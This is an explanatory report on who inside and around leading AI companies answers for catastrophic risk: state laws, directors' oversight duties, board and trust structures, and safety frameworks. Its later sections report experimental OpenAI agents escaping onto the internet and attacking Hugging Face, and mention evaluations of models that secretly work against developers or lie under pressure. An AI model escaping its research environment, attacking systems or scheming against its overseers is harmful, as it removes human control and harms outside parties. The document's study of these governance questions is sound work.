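New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law much closer to SB 53.

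New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. SB 53 normally allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish an annual report. The office could matter more than the difference in penalties, since specialised staff can compare companies' promises year after year. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't require a board risk committee.

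### Does federal law override the states?

The accord is not a law, so it cannot displace these state laws. The president cannot repeal them by executive order either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but each law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

The White House (2026) has also published a proposed national policy framework for AI, which Congress had not enacted as of 1 July 2026. The Cato Institute and the National Law Review still described federal legislation as a possibility after the companies signed the accord. A company that signed the accord therefore remains bound by SB 53 and cannot defend against a claim under that law by citing its promise to the president.

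The table compares the accord with the California and New York laws.

| | White House accord | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Board duty | Independent committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | Directors receive whistleblower reports and the company's responses each quarter | No required risk committee |
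| Internal check | Team checks that controls work | Company describes its own governance practices and reviews its framework each year | Largely follows SB 53 |
| External check | Independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Company discloses how it uses third parties, but need not use any | No annual outside audit |
| Publication | Audit reports can stay private | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Information about safety protocols |
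| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

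## What legal duties and what powers do directors have?

The White House accord gives directors a task but sets no penalty for doing it badly. Company law already imposes duties on them that courts can enforce, though only in narrow circumstances. Those duties depend on the state where the company is incorporated, not where it has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations. Delaware judges have written much of the American law on what directors must do about risk.

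Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, under which directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting risks to the board and must respond to warning signs. Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

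### How the courts built the oversight duty

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for sending it patients. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and faced penalties of about $250 million, according to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Its shareholders said the directors should have prevented this. William Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because they appeared to have followed sensible procedures for keeping themselves informed. But he wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely, accurate information.

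Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that *Caremark* sets the necessary conditions for oversight liability. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against its directors because the bank had a reporting system, and employees' failure to use it properly did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

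As the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020) explains, shareholders can bring a Caremark claim if the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In *Stone*, the court also settled that a breach of the oversight duty is a breach of loyalty, so a Delaware company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it, though it can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness.

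For years such claims almost always failed, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, but the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Blue Bell argued that managers ran a safety programme and regulators inspected the factories. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, replied for a unanimous court that this didn't show that the board itself had tried to oversee the most important risk in an ice cream business. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that the court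 reversed a dismissal. The court did not find the directors liable, because at that stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true and decides only whether the case can proceed.

The Boeing case of 2021 reached the same stage. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not regularly discuss it, and that they relied on managers to volunteer information. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's reassurances and treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, let both types of claim proceed: the board had no safety reporting system before the first crash, and it ignored the crash itself as a warning sign. The case settled for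 $237.5 million, which insurers paid. (Boeing had by then set up a safety committee.)

In January 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, a company's senior executives. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court held that officers must try in good faith to gather information about risks in their own area and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. But it soon dismissed the claims against the directors, because they had responded to the problem. It then dismissed the case against Fairhurst on procedural grounds, because the decision to sue him belonged to the board.

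The extension to officers matters for AI companies because their executives usually know more than their directors. A chief scientific officer who learned that a model had crossed a danger threshold and kept this from the board would be in a weaker legal position than directors who never heard about it. *McDonald's* probably doesn't apply to the research lead in the earlier invented example, who left out the worrying test score, because a research lead is not normally an officer, though as an employee they may owe the company other duties.

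### Bad faith and business risk

Even after these rulings, shareholders must show more than poor oversight. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains that they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. *Caremark Claims And California* (2018), by the law firm Allen Matkins, notes that defendants like to quote Allen's own remark that such a claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

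A board could therefore oversee AI risk badly and still be safe from a suit. In the invented example, the directors had a reporting system and received a report that the model had passed. They could have asked who chose the average, but failing to ask a good question isn't bad faith. The law gives a board good reason to put catastrophic risk on the agenda, assign it to a committee and keep minutes, but much less reason to challenge what management says.

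Courts also distinguish failing to prevent lawbreaking from misjudging business risk. Citigroup's shareholders sued after the bank lost billions of dollars on securities tied to risky American mortgages. They said the directors had ignored public signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims, because the duty of oversight is not meant to make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future. Companies make money by taking risks, and it is hard for a judge who knows the outcome to assess whether a risk was reasonable.

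The *Citigroup* ruling is a serious obstacle to using the oversight duty against a reckless AI release. If directors heard that a model had a 2% chance of enabling a large cyberattack, discussed it for an hour and approved the launch, they could say that they had weighed a risk, as the Citigroup directors did. Shareholders would reply that safety was as central to the AI company's business as it was to Blue Bell's. But food and aircraft manufacturers worked under detailed safety laws, which gave the courts something more definite to consider than a general complaint about excessive risk.

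Courts may be becoming more receptive to oversight claims. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), a law review article, describes a series of rulings in 2023 that made it easier to hold individual decision-makers accountable. However, most of the important decisions still concern whether a case may proceed, and the *McDonald's* suit established a new principle but then failed.

### Does a published safety framework change the case?

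California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This suggests a limit to the protection *Citigroup* gives directors over business risk, because Delaware directors have no discretion to break the law knowingly, even when it would be profitable. If a framework forbids releasing a model above some threshold without stronger safeguards, releasing it anyway is a breach of a California statute as well as a business risk. Directors who knowingly allowed it would find it hard to claim good faith.

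The argument seems sound when the board learns of a clear breach. SB 53 also makes the board more likely to learn of one, since directors must receive whistleblower reports every quarter. A director who had read an employee's report that the company broke its framework could not later plead ignorance, and doing nothing would resemble what the shareholders alleged in the Boeing case. European law might support a similar argument, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk.

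The shareholders' case is much weaker where the framework is vague or inadequate. If the hypothetical framework didn't specify whether the highest score or the average counted, directors could honestly believe that the launch complied, and the shareholders would again have to argue about business risk. The company also writes the rule and can later change it. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives their lawyers a reason to draft promises too vague or undemanding to break easily.

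Damages are another difficulty, because a derivative suit compensates the company for its loss, and a company that breaks its framework without causing an accident may lose very little. Even with an SB 53 penalty added, the loss would be tiny compared with the billions that an early release might bring in. *Conceptualizing Caremark* lists as an open problem how to calculate damages when a company profited from evading regulations. The framework laws therefore probably add most to the oversight duty after an accident has badly hurt the company, when the breach would help to show bad faith.

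### The people outside the company

Even a much stricter oversight duty would be a duty to the company and its shareholders. Someone who fell ill in an attack that an AI model made possible could try to sue the company for negligence, but could not bring a Caremark claim against its directors.

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their interests differ from the public's when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can add $20 billion to its value by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion, because they can lose at most their $1 trillion. Releasing early therefore leaves shareholders $10 billion better off in expectation than waiting, so a board that is perfectly loyal to them might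 approve it.

A company can't easily cover the gap with insurance. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, in International Business Times, reports that Anthropic warned investors it might be unable to insure against the damages from a catastrophic AI incident. If uninsured damages exceeded the company's assets, the victims would not be fully compensated.

Many shareholders own a little of nearly every large company, so in a disaster they would lose far more than the value of their AI shares. A Meta shareholder argued on similar grounds that its directors should consider harm to investors' other holdings. The Court of Chancery rejected this in 2024, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company.

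Directors' legal duties don't force a board to approve a dangerous release. Courts normally defer to an informed decision that directors make in good faith and without a personal stake, and a board can easily defend a delay as good for the company's long-term value. However, directors also seldom face legal penalties for not being cautious enough.

### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. That purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

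This status lets directors openly turn down a profitable release because it would endanger outsiders, without having to pretend that caution will be profitable in the end. Anthropic has also warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

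But the directors mostly decide how to strike the balance. Under Delaware's statute, they satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. The statute gives them no duty to the people who would benefit from the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A foundation or a wealthy critic could buy that many shares, but being the victim of an accident wouldn't give someone the right to sue over the balancing.

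PBC status also doesn't determine who chooses the directors. Two PBCs with identical purposes could behave very differently if a safety-minded trust appointed one board and an impatient founder appointed the other. A company can also give up the status, as xAI, then a Nevada PBC, did in 2024.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* describes its reorganisation in October 2025. The commercial business became OpenAI Group PBC, in which Microsoft held about 27%, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan and then announced its main terms. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

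Two other terms go beyond ordinary PBC status. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety and security committee of the foundation's board can also require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

When the arrangement began, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both. The foundation's control is therefore a less independent check than having two boards suggests. The terms might also change if OpenAI sells shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft filing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company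 advantages*).

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust elects them through a single special share that pays it nothing. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so they should have less reason than ordinary investors to favour a profitable release.

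The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter when the directors it has chosen must judge a technical dispute about a model.

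The trustees elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the public filing. In it, loops criticizes Anthropic for not having published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement, because without them outsiders could not rule out secret limits on how the trust picks directors.

The seven co-founders hold a different special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast its votes. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, so a split among the founders would give ordinary investors real influence. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose the share once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days.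 International Business Times adds that a 450-day transition period follows.

The founders can't replace the trust's four directors with that share alone, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might side with the trust in a dispute about safety, especially at a company that recruits people who worry about AI, but many of them also own shares and so have a financial interest in the company.

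Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Because the trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

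### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 they together had just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta through similar shares. Both companies were Delaware corporations at the time, so their directors owed the oversight duty, but neither was a PBC. Zuckerberg is also Meta's chief executive, whereas Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no such block of votes and could lose a dispute with his board if at least one founder supported the board.

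Musk has the most control of all. He held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, before its June 2026 public offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). One class of shares lets him elect a majority of the board, and his share of the combined votes lets him elect the rest, as SpaceX's *S-1/A* explains. Under another provision, his removal as chief executive depends on votes he controls. In most companies the board makes that decision, and the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

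SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases don't bind the courts that would judge its directors. A 2025 Texas law protects directors of listed companies from most suits unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX's bylaws also bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of the shares, Fortune (2026) reports. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, so a shareholder would need a stake of roughly $53 billion to bring such a suit, which few investors other than Musk are likely to have.

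### Which boards could stop a release?

Each of these boards could formally order a delay, except perhaps where a company's charter reserves a decision for someone else. It is less clear whether the order would stand if the chief executive or controlling shareholder opposed it.

| Company | Incorporated in | Who chooses the board | Could the board make a delay stick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | The foundation | Yes, if the foundation supports it |
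| Anthropic | Delaware | The trust chooses four directors, and the founders' share largely decides the other three | Yes, if all four trust-elected directors agree and the founders and employees don't overrule the trust |
| Alphabet | Delaware (2025) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Against the chief executive, but not against both founders |
| Meta | Delaware (2025) | Zuckerberg | Only until he replaces the directors |
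| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Musk | Only until he replaces the directors |

OpenAI has the strongest formal powers, because the foundation's committee can halt a release without winning a vote on the company's board. But legal power isn't always enough. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

At Anthropic, a single absence could decide whether the board blocks a release. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. Even without that rule, a tied vote would not stop a release that management had already approved. The trust therefore needs to keep all four seats filled if it wants its directors to be able to block a release.

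Directors at Meta and SpaceX could still make a release more awkward by refusing to approve it, resigning or recording their objections for a court or regulator to read. A founder might back down to avoid the publicity, but the choice would be his, because he can reverse any vote the directors take.

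## Who answers for catastrophic risk inside the leading AI companies?

Staff and executives may make several decisions about a dangerous model before any director hears of it. The companies' safety frameworks describe these decisions, some much more fully than others. OpenAI's documents are detailed enough for a reader to trace a result from the people who ran the test up to the directors.

### From a test to a release at OpenAI

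The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly worsen an existing threat, and the Critical threshold if it could create a threat with no real precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

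The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to some powerful systems that only its own staff use. The procedure has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, having decided beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. They send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of people from different parts of the company. The report includes anything that should affect how the group reads the scores.
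3. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and suggests improvements.
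6. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

Under these rules, the research lead in the earlier invented case, who passed on an average of 58% and left out the 64%, would have departed from the framework. OpenAI designs its tests to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. The 64% would be the result that mattered, because the tester got it with better prompts and a search tool. The advisory group would still depend on the lead's report. But employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so the tester might notice that the higher score was missing.

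A high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers how reliable the tests are. This is sensible, since a test can be badly designed, but it also makes it easier for people who want to release a model to argue for doing so.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more cautious than the other developer.

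### The advisory group and the chief executive

Under this procedure Sam Altman, as chief executive, owns the risk unless he designates someone else. He can pay for more safeguards or delay a release, and he accepts whatever risk remains. He is also responsible for the company's research, products and revenue. The EU's code of practice allows the owner of a risk to have such conflicting duties, but it calls for a different executive to monitor the risk.

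The advisory group does some of that monitoring from a weak position. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". When the group wants more safeguards, its recommendations are supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group may have more influence than this suggests. OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, so a chief executive who overruled the group would leave a record that directors could ask for and that could be very embarrassing for him after an accident.

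The group also oversees compliance with the framework. The people who recommended a release may therefore later judge whether the company handled it properly, and an internal auditor would refuse to do both jobs.

### How the board's committee can intervene

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

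In a statement for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved". The framework published two months later lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but it is the board that "may reverse a decision".

The October 2025 reorganisation made the committee's power to halt a release more secure. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI, set out in a memorandum with California and a statement by Delaware. The group considers the most important to be the rule that directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions on safety and security. Kolter also gained the right to observe the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, so he does not have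 to rely entirely on what executives choose to send his committee.

The framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee chooses to intervene. The committee's influence therefore depends heavily on how early it hears about a planned release, and the framework sets no deadline for telling it.

### OpenAI's duties under European and Californian law

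OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. It assigns responsibility to companies rather than named people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes".

This arrangement may formally satisfy the code, but it's unclear how much the Irish directors could do. They might refuse to put a model on the European market, but the document gives them no stated power over how OpenAI trains its models or whether it releases them elsewhere.

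The document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*, and so to the chief executive and the advisory group, for the details of who decides. It mentions a chief compliance officer, a head of safety systems and a head of preparedness, but only as people who can propose changes to the text. It does not explicitly give any of them the job of monitoring the risk independently of research and product work. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the code, so the full version may assign these roles more clearly.

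OpenAI promises to assess the adequacy of this framework at least every 12 months. For the EU code, the assessment also leads to a remediation plan if the company finds that it has broken the rules. The legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. But the document doesn't require OpenAI to send them the assessment itself, so the directors might never see the reasoning if the assessors concluded that nothing needed to change.

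OpenAI's "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" are supposed to ensure that the people who manage risk follow the framework. Compliance staff can do this competently, but the document doesn't mention an internal audit function that reports to the board or require an outside review of the framework. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, but about a model's risks or safeguards rather than the framework itself.

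### Decisions before a release

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A committee that examined only releases couldn't have prevented this, because the agents were still in OpenAI's research environment. The *Preparedness Framework* allows for checks during development, but most of its steps lead up to a release.

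OpenAI has since proposed more checks during training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

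In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, so outsiders can't tell which decisions either body must see, and the extra reviews help directors only if someone has to tell them about them.

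The cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this procedure. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the rating triggered stronger safeguards.

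The *Preparedness Framework* said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August the company was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and it apparently classified Astra under the old one. This may not count as a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but it means the company applied its strictest category before finishing the rules for it.

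### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the safety framework. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping this post and letting staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. As at OpenAI, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether to go ahead, and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. The board had to approve changes to the policy.

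A chief executive who needs a second person's agreement has less freedom than one who only receives advice, but how much less depends on who the second person is. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024. He has the technical knowledge to question a weak argument for release, but he also has a large stake in the company's research. An employee who thought researchers had broken the policy would report them to one of the company's most senior scientists. His research role would also rule him out as the independent monitor the EU code describes.

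At the time of the appointment, Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work. It disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late in the policy's first year. Few companies publish even such small breaches of their own rules.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, includes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets goals for the company's safety work. It has separate provisions on how to select outside reviewers for the Risk Reports, when they do the review, what access they receive and what they cover.

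Version 3.2 followed in April and expanded the trust's role. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps separate sections on external review and governance.

The trust's power to approve reviewers is useful because Anthropic would otherwise choose its own critics. The trustees aren't supposed to have a financial interest in the company, so they have less reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. But they may struggle to judge technical competence, since only one of the four trustees in October was a scientist. They also get their briefings from the company they are supposed to check. Approving reviewers doesn't allow the trust to stop a release, and it would need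 the directors it elects to do that.

An outside review of a Risk Report can examine whether Anthropic's reasoning about a danger is sound, so it is closer to an adequacy assessment. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised an adherence assessment, a roughly annual outside check on whether it had followed its main procedures. It said it would do similar checks internally more often.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
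|---|---|---|
| Responsible executive | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together (2025 policy) |
| Also runs research or product? | Yes, the chief executive runs the whole company | Yes, and the officer appointed in 2024 was also chief science officer |
| Board body | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board; OpenAI Ireland's board for EU purposes | Full board, with the trust as a separate body that receives briefings |
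| Stated power to halt | The committee can halt a release | The officer's approval was necessary for relevant training and deployment decisions (2025 policy) |
| Internal audit of the framework | Legal and compliance reviews, with no audit function named | Internal checks on whether staff followed procedures (2025 policy) |
| Outside review of the framework | Not required | Reviews of Risk Reports by reviewers whom the trust approves; yearly check on procedures (2025 policy) |

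### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company must have a response plan for any model that reaches an alert threshold, a score that warns of a dangerous capability. A body such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council must approve the plan. A governance body must also accept a safety case before the company makes such a model generally available.

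Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025, which reviewed how the company was carrying out its safety framework. A council can have more expertise than one executive, but if an approved release went badly wrong, it would be hard to say which member should answer for it.

Alphabet's board oversees DeepMind. In 2024 the investor Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet to add oversight of AI to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal and shareholders rejected it. The committee already had a general remit to look at major risks, so it could discuss catastrophic AI risk without a new charter. But an explicit duty would make the subject harder for the committee to neglect, and would help a court judge whether the committee had neglected it.

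Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the deployment decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. The framework is also subject to the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight, and the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees responsible AI. Microsoft's established audit department is an advantage over young developers that have to create one, but its auditors may not have the expertise to examine a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities, and they may not have examined one.

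Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta stops developing a model that poses a "critical" risk, and withholds one that poses a "high" risk, until it has reduced the risk enough. Senior leaders review the evidence and make these decisions. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls the management and the board, the rule's effect depends heavily on him.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers. It also contains unusually concrete limits. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. An auditor could check that figure more easily than OpenAI's holistic judgment. But a model could lie in 49% of these tests and still pass, so a clear threshold can also be a very weak one.

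### Filling the roles in the White House accord

In November, ahead of the accord's first deadline, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The company said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

All four will do work closer to evaluation than to auditing. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its safety framework. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so OpenAI may still have kept its promise.

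Altman had also made a stronger promise in September, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of this pledge. He hopes they are a step towards it.

The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate for the independent board committee that the accord requires. It belongs to the foundation's board, not the signatory company's, but this seems a minor objection because the foundation controls the company and the committee can already halt a release. The internal team that the accord requires is harder to match to an existing body. The advisory group makes recommendations on individual releases, so it would be checking controls it had helped to approve. Microsoft did not sign the accord, so it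 has none of these roles to fill.

### What the comparative scores count

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The experts base their grades on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. One of the six graded areas, governance and accountability, covers a company's legal structure and mandate, the quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its record of letting employees speak up.

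These criteria are reasonable, but they don't show who can stop a release. A company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy but no internal audit of its safety framework. The French nonprofit SaferAI looks more directly at risk management, and its governance criteria include internal audit and board oversight. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% overall. Meta ranked ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but behind it in the index, which suggests that the rankings depend a good deal on what the graders count.

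Both exercises depend largely on what the companies disclose. A company that explains its procedures clearly will probably score better than one that follows good procedures in private. The graders also can't easily tell whether a company still follows the procedures it has published.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework refers to a head of preparedness. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company may have moved staff around, and the two sides may be describing the result differently. Either way, people outside OpenAI had trouble establishing whether one of its main safety teams still existed, which is a simpler question than whether the team had any influence.

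The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the advisory group and the board's committee, which existed throughout, didn't prevent the failure. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but no individual executive or director, though it leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants.

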